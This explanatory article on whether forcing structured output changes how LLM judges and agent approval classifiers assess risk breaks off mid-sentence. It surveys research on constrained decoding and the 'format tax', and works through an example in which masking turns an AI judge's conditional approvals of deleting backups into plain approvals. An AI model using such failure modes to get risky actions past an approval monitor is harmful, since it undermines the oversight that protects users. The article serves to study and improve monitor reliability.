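# Does forcing structured output change how well language models judge risk?

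## What does it mean to force a judgement into a fixed format?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade, label or classify something. Websites use LLM judges to screen posts for harmful content, and researchers use them to mark thousands of answers. Developers of AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands and calling other software) use them to decide whether the agent's next action may go ahead. A judge used this way is called an approval classifier. In all these uses, another program reads the judge's answer, and prose is hard for a program to parse reliably. Developers therefore ask for structured output, which is text in a fixed format, usually JSON, a notation that stores data as named fields with values. The verdict is the part of the output that the program acts on, such as the word "block" in a `decision` field.

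Anthropic promised exact structure "without any impact to model performance" in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), the post that launched the feature for its Claude models. Whether that holds for judgements about risk is an empirical question. It is worth checking because the required format becomes part of the text the model uses to work out its verdict.

### How a model writes a verdict

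A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the instructions, the material it is judging and whatever it has already written. Software picks one token, either the most likely or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. Earlier parts of an answer can therefore influence only later parts. If the software draws at random, the same case can get different verdicts on two runs.

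A prompt can turn a language model into a judge without any change to the model itself. In *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) had about 64,000 machine-written factual claims to check, far too many to check by hand. They gave three small models each claim, its label, and the question and correct answer behind it. The prompt asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the label was correct and whether the claim made sense on its own, and requested a few sentences of justification.

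An invented case will serve for approval decisions. A user tells a coding agent to "free up some space". The agent finds 400 gigabytes of old database backups and asks to run a command that deletes them. Before the command runs, an approval classifier receives the user's message, the command and an instruction to assess the risk. In free text it might write:

> Deleting these files would free the space the user wants. But they are database backups, the user never mentioned them, and I see no sign of another copy. If the database failed next week, nobody could restore it. I would call this high risk and ask the user first.

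In a fixed format with three fields, the same judgement might come out like this:

```json
{
  "reason": "The user never mentioned backups, and there is no sign of another copy.",
  "risk_level": "high",
  "decision": "block"
}
```

Suppose the risk level can be low, medium or high, and the decision can be approve or block. The JSON is much easier to act on, since a program only has to look up `decision`. But it expresses a slightly different judgement, because the free-text version recommended asking the user and the format has no label for that. The order of the fields also matters. The model writes the reason and the risk level before the decision, so they affect the probabilities of "approve" and "block". If the fields were reversed, the model would write its reason after making the decision.

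### Four ways to obtain structure

The loosest way to impose a format is to tell the model in the prompt to reply only in JSON with certain fields, with nothing to enforce the request. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the usual failures as broken syntax, missing fields and values of the wrong type. Training reduces these failures, but OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that a model trained for the purpose matched complicated formats only 93% of the time, which the company judged too unreliable to build on.

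JSON mode is one step stricter. It ensures that the output is valid JSON, except in edge cases such as cut-off answers, but lets the model choose the fields. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* recommends JSON mode only where the stricter method is unavailable. Developers still have to ask for JSON in the prompt; otherwise the model may produce blank space until it reaches its output limit.

The stricter method, constrained decoding, starts from a schema, a formal description of the allowed fields, their types, their order and their permitted values. The software that runs the model turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After every token, it gives zero probability to any token that the grammar doesn't allow next. Red Hat (2025) describes how vLLM, a widely used program for running models, tracks the position in the schema and updates the list of allowed tokens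 as the model generates each field. In the backup case, once the model has opened the value of `risk_level`, it can only choose tokens that lead to low, medium or high.

Providers implement structured output differently, and some of the differences can affect the verdict. OpenAI returns fields in the order of the schema. Anthropic does too, except that it puts required fields before optional ones, so a developer who lists `reason` first but marks it as optional will get the decision first and the reason last. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) illustrates its own ordering guarantee with a spam filter whose schema offers two alternative sets of fields: a reason and a spam type for spam, or a summary and a safety flag for anything else. The model therefore commits to a verdict when it writes "reason" or "summary" as the name of the first field, before it gives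 any reason. Features called "structured outputs" also vary in how strictly they enforce the schema. *Structured Outputs*, from the model-hosting company Groq, covers both a strict mode with constrained decoding and a best-effort mode that can return JSON with the wrong fields.

The last way is a forced function call. In a function call, the model names a piece of software and supplies its inputs as JSON. A developer can define a function, say `record_verdict`, whose inputs are the reason, the risk level and the decision, and then require the model to call it. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* lists four settings: the model may choose whether to call a function, must call one of those available, must call a particular one, or cannot call any. The interface forces a call by writing the start of the model's reply. As Anthropic's *Define tools* explains, the model therefore gives no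 explanation before the call, even if the prompt asks for one.

Forcing a tool call guarantees only that the model makes the call. To guarantee the form of the inputs, the developer must also enforce the schema. Forcing does not prevent extra calls either. In *Tool choice*, Albert (2024) forced a small Claude model to rate the sentiment of a tweet about adopting cats, and the model also called a calculator to add up the cats. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject forced calls. With these models, a developer can guarantee the form of any call, but not that the model will make one.

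| Method | What it guarantees | An answer to the backup case that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | Nothing | `Sure! Deleting these looks fine.` |
| JSON mode | Valid JSON, if the answer is complete | `{"answer": "probably fine"}` |
| Schema with constrained decoding | The right fields, types and labels, if the answer is complete | `{"reason": "Old files.", "risk_level": "low", "decision": "approve"}` |
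| Forced function call | A call to the function; correct inputs only with schema enforcement | `record_verdict` with the same three values |

The answer in the third row satisfies the schema but approves the deletion of what may be the only backups. No method in the table guarantees a correct verdict. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that the model may still make mistakes "within the values of the JSON object". It also warns that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it. If a bug elsewhere sends the judge an empty command, the judge may well return a risk level anyway, which can hide the bug. The programmer Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as saying that failures are rarer but more catastrophic with enforced formats, because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

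### Where hidden thinking sits

Many current models reason before they answer. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as using internal reasoning tokens before they produce a response. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the same kind of text, which appears in separate blocks before the answer and which developers see at most in summary. The schema normally doesn't constrain this hidden thinking. The November 2025 version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that the grammar applies to the model's direct output, not to its thinking. A judge of this kind can therefore reason about the backup case at length before it writes the opening brace. The `reason` field is then a short account written after most of the reasoning is done, and it may not match the reasoning that led to the decision.

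All this depends on settings that are easy to overlook. SGLang, another program for running models, lifts the grammar during thinking only if the operator enables an option when starting the server. On the Claude models that accept a forced function call, forcing one removes the thinking. In Albert's example, which used a tweet about a meal, Claude Haiku 5.5 used 159 thinking tokens when the function call was optional and none when it had to call the sentiment function. When the call was optional, it didn't make one and replied with a question about what was for dinner. By contrast, developers cannot turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, although these models may still skip it for a request that looks simple.

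Developers cannot always record a model's reasoning by adding a field for it to the schema. Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead the model to refuse, and advises asking for a short explanation instead.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a team tests its approval classifier on 100 requests that people have sorted into 20 dangerous and 80 harmless. The classifier approves 3 of the 20 dangerous requests, so its false approval rate is 15%. It blocks 8 of the 80 harmless ones, so its false block rate is 10%. Many papers call these the false-negative and false-positive rates, because they treat danger as the thing to detect. The classifier's overall accuracy is 89%, only 9 percentage points higher than if it had approved every request.

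Real traffic usually contains far fewer dangerous requests. If 10 in every 10,000 requests were dangerous, the same two rates would produce one or two dangerous approvals and about a thousand needless blocks, which users would notice.

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. The judge may state its confidence as a number in a field, or software may compute it from the token probabilities. If the judge attaches 90% confidence to 50 verdicts and 45 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 35 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A judge is consistent if it gives the same case the same verdict on repeated runs, or after a change that should make no difference, such as renaming a field. A judge that blocks the backup deletion in seven of ten runs and approves it in the other three is inconsistent. Consistency does not guarantee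 accuracy, since a judge that approves the deletion in all ten runs is consistent but wrong each time.

These measures assume that every request gets a verdict, but some don't. The judge model may refuse to answer on safety grounds, the reply may hit its length limit halfway through, or a content filter may stop it. A system that fails closed treats any missing or unreadable verdict as a refusal of the action. If 10 requests in 1,000 come back without a usable verdict and 2 of those are dangerous, failing closed blocks all 10, including 8 safe ones, while letting them through approves 2 dangerous actions that no judge assessed. The missing cases may also be more dangerous than average, since something alarming in the request presumably triggers a safety refusal.

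A program can easily misread a judge's answer. Anthropic returns a refusal with the same success code as a normal answer, so a program that checks only for error codes will miss it. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that a label's capitalization will match the specified format, so a program that blocks only "High risk" will approve an action the judge labels "High Risk". It is safer to approve an action only when the answer is complete and contains the approval label.

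Theologitis and colleagues took a similar precaution with doubtful verdicts. Their prompt told the three judges, "If you are unsure, answer no", and a single "no" from any judge on any question discarded the claim. On 150 claims that people had checked, the panel caught all four bad ones, which is encouraging, but four is far too few to establish a low error rate. On the full set, the panel discarded about 14% of the claims. Losing some good claims this way is acceptable when building a benchmark, but an agent that stopped one time in seven would frustrate its users.

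### What changes when a team "switches to JSON"

Suppose the team replaces its free-text judge with the three-field version and the false approval rate rises from 15% to 25%. At least four things may have changed at once, so JSON may not be the cause.

The prompt is different, since it now describes a format and contains field names. It can change even if the team keeps its own wording, because Anthropic adds a system prompt about the format whenever a developer turns on structured outputs. That one setting therefore changes both the prompt and the decoder. The room for reasoning has probably shrunk from a paragraph to a one-line `reason` field, or to nothing if the call is forced and has no such field. The allowed labels no longer include "ask the user first". The decoder used to permit any token and now permits only those that fit the schema.

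In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separate some of these experimentally. They define the format tax as performance with free-form output minus performance with structured output on the same task, so a positive number means that the format reduced performance. They measure the decoder's effect by running a prompt that requests the format with and without constrained decoding. They measure the remaining effects by comparing the unconstrained runs with a free-form baseline. They vary the room for reasoning by turning hidden thinking on, or by letting the model answer freely in one call and convert the answer in a second. They don't test a grammar imposed on a model whose prompt never mentions the format, because that combination produces incoherent text.

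Lee and colleagues' design does not test the effect of limiting which labels a judge can choose. They use mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks, and the right answer to an equation is the same in any format. A risk judgement, however, may change if the format leaves out the label the judge would have chosen. To find out whether the missing `ask_user` label caused the extra approvals, the team would have to run the test again, either telling the free-text judge to end with "approve" or "block", or giving the JSON judge `ask_user` as a third option.

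## Does blocking invalid tokens distort the verdict?

Constrained decoding is the easiest to analyze of the changes that come with a switch to JSON. It follows a simple formula, so part of its effect on the verdict can be calculated.

### The masking formula

Setting the probability of invalid tokens to zero is called masking. At each step, the decoder then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to one again:

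> masked probability of an allowed token = its original probability ÷ Z
>
> masked probability of any other token = 0

Z is the combined probability of the tokens that the schema allows at that step. Suppose the judge in the backup case has reached the value of `decision` and gives "approve" 0.2, "block" 0.6 and everything else 0.2. Z is then 0.8, so masking raises "approve" to 0.25 and "block" to 0.75. "Block" remains three times as likely as "approve", because masking never changes the odds between two permitted tokens within a single step. Any distortion of the verdict must come from a token that the schema forbids or from the way several steps combine.

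### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking invalid tokens cannot make a correct answer less likely if three conditions hold. The prompt and any reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without the mask. The schema must permit the correct answer. Finally, an answer in the wrong format must count as wrong, even if its content is right.

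The proof is short. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Masking divides each of these by the Z for that step. For an answer of T tokens, this gives:

> masked probability of the answer = original probability ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Every Z is above zero and at most one, so their product is too, and dividing by it cannot make the answer less likely. If the mask removes any token that the model might have chosen along the way, some Z is below one and the correct answer becomes more likely, as happened with "block" above.

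The guarantee also holds when the software always picks the most likely token, as it did in most of Nguyen and colleagues' tests. If the unmasked model reaches the correct answer this way, each token in that answer was more likely than every alternative, including those the mask leaves.

Constraints on the reasoning itself carry no such guarantee. A constraint could ensure failure by excluding all good reasoning, or ensure success by permitting only good reasoning. Any realistic constraint removes some good and some bad reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that its effect cannot be predicted in general.

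### Tests on open models

Nguyen and colleagues used eleven open models from four families. Ten, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, attempted the tasks, and a 32-billion-parameter model extracted answers from free text. The tasks were school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), competition mathematics, and puzzles that require joining the last letters of four or eight names.

They compared three kinds of constraint. A format constraint requires only the right shape, such as a JSON object whose answer field can hold any text. A validity constraint also limits the answer, for example to exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint dictates part of the reasoning, in this case by making it begin with "Let's think step by step". On the four-name puzzle, the first two had very different effects:

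| Model and method | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning inside JSON | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning inside JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Llama3-8B, free reasoning, then JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |

The format constraint made a large difference only where the model had often broken the format. The most extreme case was Gemma2-9B on the school mathematics problems. Without a mask, software could read only 0.2% of its answers, so the model scored 0%, compared with 86.7% with both constraints.

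These gains depend partly on strict scoring. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct JSON object as a failure if the model wrapped it in a Markdown code fence (the marks that set off a block of code). They argue that the schema should allow the fence if such answers are acceptable, because otherwise the mask removes acceptable answers and the proof no longer applies. Their position is consistent, but a parser that strips the fence would have recovered some of these answers without masking.

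Validity constraints helped more reliably, by up to 17.4 percentage points. Asked to join the last letters of Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, one model listed the right letters (a, a, d, y) but then wrote "aaday". When the schema required four letters, it wrote "aady". A judge's list of labels is also a validity constraint, but it carries less information because it permits both "approve" and "block" for every request, while the four-letter rule excludes many wrong answers.

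The paper's closest task to judging is a preliminary test in which four Qwen models classified film reviews as positive or negative. A mask that permitted only those two labels left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it from 94.6% to 94.8% for the fourth. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points when another mask permitted only substitutes such as "favorable" and "disappointing", although the prompt still asked for the original words.

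Reasoning constraints had mixed results. On the competition problems, the required opening phrase raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. However, scores varied by several points between runs.

### When the schema forbids the right answer

The proof fails if the schema excludes the correct answer, and developers may not notice that it does. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, found this problem with a mask that enforces the rules of the programming language TypeScript. TypeScript allows calls to functions defined further down in the program, but the mask did not support them. In one task, a model had to check whether numbers are palindromes. Without the mask, it wrote a call to `isPalindrome` and defined the function below. With the mask, it wrote "is", could not continue with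 "Palindrome", and completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that checks for something else, so the program followed TypeScript's rules but gave wrong results.

Such cases were common enough to outweigh the benefits. On one set of programming problems, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% without the mask and 72.3% with it. Biagiola and colleagues then tested TOML, a simple language for configuration files, where a mask can permit everything that is valid. The complete mask improved correctness by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. When they made the mask block some valid features, correctness fell by as much as 97%.

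A verdict schema is far simpler than TypeScript, but it can still leave out the label the model would have chosen. It can also conflict with how the model divides text into tokens. For example, a model may normally write a quotation mark and the start of a word as one token, while the mask accepts the quotation mark only on its own. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can significantly reduce accuracy.

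### Answers that are right but unreadable

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula and conclude that masking does serious harm. They gave six models 500 mathematics problems and scored only whether the final answer was right. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described a JSON schema, and 47.6% when a mask also enforced it. Across the six models, adding the mask lowered scores by between 9 and 28 points. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of the format tax to the prompt.

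Reddy and colleagues' other results largely resolve the conflict with the proof. On the same problems, the mask barely changed how many answers were both correct and in valid JSON. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on this measure with the prompt alone and 47.6% with the mask, and none of the six models lost more than 0.4 points. Apparently, the unmasked models often reached the right answer but didn't give it in valid JSON. The mask kept them from solving the problems in any other form. It also changed the reasoning, because the schema required the model to write its working as a list of JSON strings.

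The strict scores don't always fit the proof. On the school mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 91.1% to 86.4%. This drop is hard to explain if the prompts were identical and the schema allowed everything the scorer accepted, so the runs probably differed in some other way.

Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens. The distortion is zero when Z is 1 and grows as Z shrinks. Z can be tiny at the first character of a JSON answer, where the model might otherwise begin "The answer is". But a low Z there does not by itself favor one verdict. If every valid answer begins with the same brace, masking divides all their probabilities by the same number. The odds between valid answers shift only when Z differs from one to another.

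Their example is the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. A model that had to fill in a single answer field wrote 27, but it gave the correct answer, 14, after writing a free-text draft. They attribute the error to the low probability of the required JSON tokens. However, 27 is the result of the first step, dividing 81 by 3, so the lack of space for working could also explain the error. Their proposed remedy, having the model write a draft before it fills in the schema, raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models and four datasets. But the draft gives the model room to reason as well as making the JSON tokens more likely, so either may explain the gain.

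### Masking and the model's own distribution

Suppose a team ran an unmasked judge thousands of times on one request and kept only the valid outputs. Their proportions would show which verdicts the model favors when it answers in the right format. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that constrained decoding should reproduce these proportions, and show that masking often doesn't.

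To produce valid outputs in the same relative proportions as the unconstrained model, the decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely after that token, would finish with a valid output. Masking instead multiplies it by one if any valid ending exists, however unlikely, and by zero if none does. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that masking can therefore commit to an opening whose most likely continuations are all invalid. The decoder then has to finish with something the model would rarely have written.

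Park and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar that accepts only five-digit binary strings, namely 00000 and the sixteen strings that begin with 1. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a model that assigns 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. Each of the 17 valid strings should then appear one time in 17. But a masked decoder begins with 0 half the time and must then write 00000, so this one string makes up half of the output. The effect can also stop a model from following instructions. When Park and colleagues asked a Mixtral model for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time when unconstrained, but only 30% of the time with masking under this grammar.

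Exact correction is generally impractical for long outputs, because the decoder would need the total probability of all valid continuations. Park and colleagues approximate it by sampling repeatedly and learning which openings tend to fail, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that their method can need thousands of samples to start converging. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model for each grammar to estimate the chance of a valid ending. Their best versions came four to five times closer to the correct proportions than masking, by a standard statistical measure of distance, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

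Correcting the proportions does not always improve the answers. Park and colleagues compared their correction with masking on problems that both methods could solve. The correction produced right answers 38% more often on one family of programming tasks and 73% less often on another, where it converged slowly.

When the output is only a verdict, exact correction is easy if the software has access to the model's probabilities. It can compute the probability of each complete permitted answer, including the token that ends it, and rescale those probabilities to sum to 1. A free-text `reason` field rules this out because it has too many possible values.

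### How a conditional approval becomes an approval

Suppose a judge must answer a request to delete the backups with a single word, "allow" or "deny". Its first token is "allow" with probability 0.30, "deny" with 0.25, and something else, such as "It", with 0.45. After "allow", the model ends its answer with probability 0.2 and otherwise adds a condition, such as "if another copy exists". After "deny", it ends with probability 0.9.

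Without a mask, the probability of a bare "allow" is 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the probability of a bare "deny" is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. A program that accepts only the exact labels can't read the remaining 71.5% of answers. With a mask, the first token must be one of the two labels, so "allow" gets 0.30 ÷ 0.55 = 0.545 and "deny" gets 0.455. The mask then forces the answer to end, so the probabilities of stopping after each label (0.2 and 0.9) no longer affect the result.

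The third possibility is to discard unreadable answers and ask again until a valid one arrives, which takes three or four attempts on average. This gives the model's own distribution over valid outputs, in which "deny" has a probability of 0.225 ÷ 0.285 = 0.79.

| How the system gets its verdict | Allowed | Denied | Unreadable, so blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, fails closed | 6% | 22.5% | 71.5% |
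| No mask, repeats until valid | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Mask | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0% |

If "deny" is correct, masking doubles its probability from 22.5% to 45.5%, in line with Nguyen and colleagues' theorem. The theorem also covers the other permitted answers, including the wrong one, and masking makes "allow" nine times as likely. "Allow" gains more because the model rarely stops after it, so masking divides its probability by 0.55 × 0.2, compared with 0.55 × 0.9 for "deny".

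In a system that fails closed, unreadable answers count as refusals. Masking turns many of them into approvals, so the false approval rate on requests like this one rises from 6% to about 55%. A benchmark that scored only correct labels would record an improvement. Software that stored the rescaled probability as the judge's confidence would also log 55% for an approval that the model would have given without conditions only 6% of the time.

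Masking also has a benefit. If the deletion were harmless, the unmasked system would wrongly block it 94% of the time, and masking would cut that to about 45%. A team might reasonably accept some extra false approvals in exchange for fewer false blocks, but it can't compare the two kinds of error if it measures only accuracy.

These numbers are deliberately extreme. The theorem implies that "allow" can gain at most the share of probability that previously went to unreadable answers, because no permitted answer loses probability. If 1% of a judge's answers to dangerous requests were unreadable, masking could add at most 1 percentage point to the false approval rate, as long as the prompt and any earlier reasoning stayed the same. In the film-review test, the models probably gave a clean label almost every time, which would explain why masking changed so little.

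The relevant figure is the share of unreadable answers among dangerous requests, which an average over all traffic can hide. A judge may give clean answers to routine requests and add conditions mainly to risky ones. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and 1% of all answers are unreadable, those 100 unreadable answers could include all 10 dangerous cases.

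## Does asking for JSON make the model reason worse?

The proof that masking does no harm applies only when the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. A team that switches a judge to JSON usually changes both. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much this reduces accuracy, and most of their evidence comes from math problems and logic puzzles.

### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on five models, all weak by today's standards. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K school mathematics problems, the last-letter puzzle, and Shuffled Objects, in which the model must work out who ends up with what after people swap items. The structured formats had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. On GSM8K, asking for JSON lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 76.6% to 49.3%, Llama 3 8B's from 74.7% to 48.9%,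 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 86.5% to 23.4%. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%.

Some of this loss probably came from parsing failures rather than worse reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies and 23% of Llama's did not parse, and these shares are close to the two models' losses. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing failures are not the main cause, which is convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, since nearly all its replies parsed. JSON mode did even worse on the last-letter puzzle, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored under 2%. All of its replies put the answer before the reason, so the model answered without first working through the problem.

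The pattern was different on four classification tasks, which are closer to what a judge does. On a task that involved choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 84.9% in JSON mode. On a task about stereotypes, Llama 3 8B scored 65.3% in free text, 39.5% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 74.6% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps by narrowing the possible answers. That can't explain why Gemini improved when the prompt merely asked for JSON, because a prompt doesn't restrict which answers the model can give. Perhaps its free-text answers were just harder to match to a disease on the list.

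The main rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, came from .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation and so has an interest in the answer. Kurt showed that one of the JSON-mode prompts given to Llama contained the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, a field or JSON. He also rescored one set of Llama's recorded free-text replies in three ways: 35% counted as correct under a strict pattern-matcher, 57% under the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers, and 61% under a more flexible set of patterns. With better prompts, Llama scored slightly higher with enforced structure than without it on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%).

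The developer Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that Kurt's "unstructured" prompt had also asked for JSON on two of the three tasks, so Kurt had mostly measured the effect of the mask and not of the request. Castillo gave the free-text condition a plain layout and still found no loss for Llama. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well either way on two tasks, but on Shuffled Objects an enforced schema lowered its score from 95.1% to 89.8%, or from 92.7% to 65.9% when the prompt included three worked examples.

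Castillo then tested Gemini 1.5 Flash in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024). Asking for JSON gave roughly the same scores as free text, but enforcing a schema lowered the Shuffled Objects score from 97.2% in free text to 86.2%. Tam and colleagues had measured only 58.2% for the same model on that puzzle in free text. Castillo's prompts and scoring therefore raised the free-text score by 39 points, a larger change than any format effect he found.

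Both critics left out the classification tasks because structured output had done well on them. The dispute therefore added little evidence about the kind of task a judge performs.

### The request or the mask?

Lee and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, testing six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones on JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX output. The schemas were short, with a reasoning field followed by an answer field.

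They counted a correct answer even if its format was invalid. Their first scoring program for mathematics still missed many correct answers, such as "10%" where the answer key had "10", and it missed more in structured replies. When they replaced it with a language model that compared the two answers, the average format tax on mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring.

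Every open model still lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points when the prompt only asked for the format and by 2.3 to 8.7 points when a mask also enforced it. To find the source of the loss, Lee and colleagues compared structured runs with free text across 72 combinations of model, task and format. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to produce it. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

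The mask had a larger effect on mathematics in JSON than it did on average. Asking for JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score by 9.1 points, and adding the mask increased the loss to 15.6. For SmolLM3-3B, the loss grew from 11.9 to 22.8 points. These results are closer to what Reddy and colleagues found when they enforced JSON on mathematics problems. The mask generally did less harm on Lee and colleagues' science questions and logic puzzles, which were multiple-choice.

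Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, blames the token mask that enforces the JSON grammar. On 200 GSM8K problems with hidden thinking turned off, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.9% in free text, 80.5% when the prompt asked for JSON and 55.2% when a grammar enforced it. Qwen3-8B did slightly better in JSON, scoring 90.9%, 95.1% and 93.9% in the same order. But Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found that merely asking for JSON lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 83.6% to 58.6%, also on 200 GSM8K problems. The drop was almost as large among the replies that parsed, so unreadable replies don't explain it.

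The two teams started from nearly the same free-text score and saw it fall by about 25 points, but they traced the loss to different causes. One possible reason is that models don't always follow a request for JSON. Without a mask, only 56% of the structured replies in Lee and colleagues' tests were valid. If a model reasons in prose and then adds some JSON, the request appears harmless, and the loss appears to come from the mask, which prevents the prose. If another prompt gets the same model to comply fully, the request appears to cause the loss. Neither team tests this explanation. If it is right, how much of the loss comes from the request and how much from the mask depends on how reliably the model follows the request, so a result from one prompt can't be assumed to hold for another.

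The newer commercial models did much better. In Lee and colleagues' tests, asking for structured output did not lower scores on average for Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano gained 13.5 points on the logic puzzles in JSON, apparently because the template made it work through the clues more reliably. But it lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforced JSON did not cause a similar drop, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON.

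### What a long schema does to the working

One explanation for the worse performance is that a format changes how much the model writes. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the length changed most, in either direction, and least likely when it hardly changed. Some of these reversals are noise, since Lee and colleagues drew only one answer per question with plenty of randomness, but noise alone would not obviously produce this link with length.

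In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions that come with it. A long JSON schema also requires more content, which might hurt reasoning by itself. Fan therefore wrote a detailed prose prompt with the same requirements as the schema (a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach, checked steps and a final verification) but let the model answer in ordinary text. The test set was 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark.

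| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | Detailed JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's score fell 8 points with the extra demands and another 28 when the reply had to be in JSON. Fan thinks formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, and that Sonnet had capacity to spare. The evidence for Sonnet is weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later ran a similar test of the detailed schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run, while its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes this to changes in Anthropic's service. Even so, a developer whose judge's score dropped 30 points with one schema and not with the others would reasonably call that a format effect.

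Much of Haiku's loss came from a limit on reply length. Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit before finishing. The final answer was the last field in the schema, so these replies usually never got to it. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, only 2% were cut off and Haiku scored 84.0%, which leaves a gap of 4.7 points. Fan reports no failures to extract an answer, but the scoring program took the last number in any reply it couldn't parse, so an unfinished solution could count as a wrong answer.

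Token limits can distort the free-text side of a comparison too. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27% in free text on the GSM8K benchmark, compared with its usual score of about 92%. Verma had left hidden thinking on, and the model used up its tokens before it reached an answer.

### Why Haiku 4.5 shows no tax in one study and a large one in another

Lee and colleagues found that JSON did Haiku 4.5 no harm on mathematics, two months before Fan reported a loss of 36 points. Fan suggests that earlier tests were too easy to reveal the problem. Fan's own results point to the length of the schema and the token limit instead:

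| Test of Haiku 4.5 | Problems | JSON schema | Token limit | Change from free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 500, mixed difficulty | Two fields | 8,192 | +1.1 points |
| Fan | 100, hardest level | Two fields | Apparently 2,048 | +4.3 points |
| Fan | 100, hardest level | Seven sections | 2,048 | −36.2 points |
| Fan | 100, hardest level | Seven sections | 8,192 | −4.7 points |

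On the hardest problems, Haiku's accuracy did not drop with a two-field schema. These problems were not much harder for it than Lee and colleagues' set, since it scored 88.7% on them in free text and 91.8% on that set. The large loss appeared only when a long schema was combined with a short length limit.

Difficulty may still matter for other models and harder tests. Fan gave Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. The difference is seven problems and could be due to chance. With hidden thinking on, the model scored 94.7% in JSON.

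GPT-4o-mini's losses had nothing to do with the token limit. None of its replies to the long schema reached 2,048 tokens, and raising the limit moved its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan also ran it through several ways of obtaining structure, on the same 100 problems:

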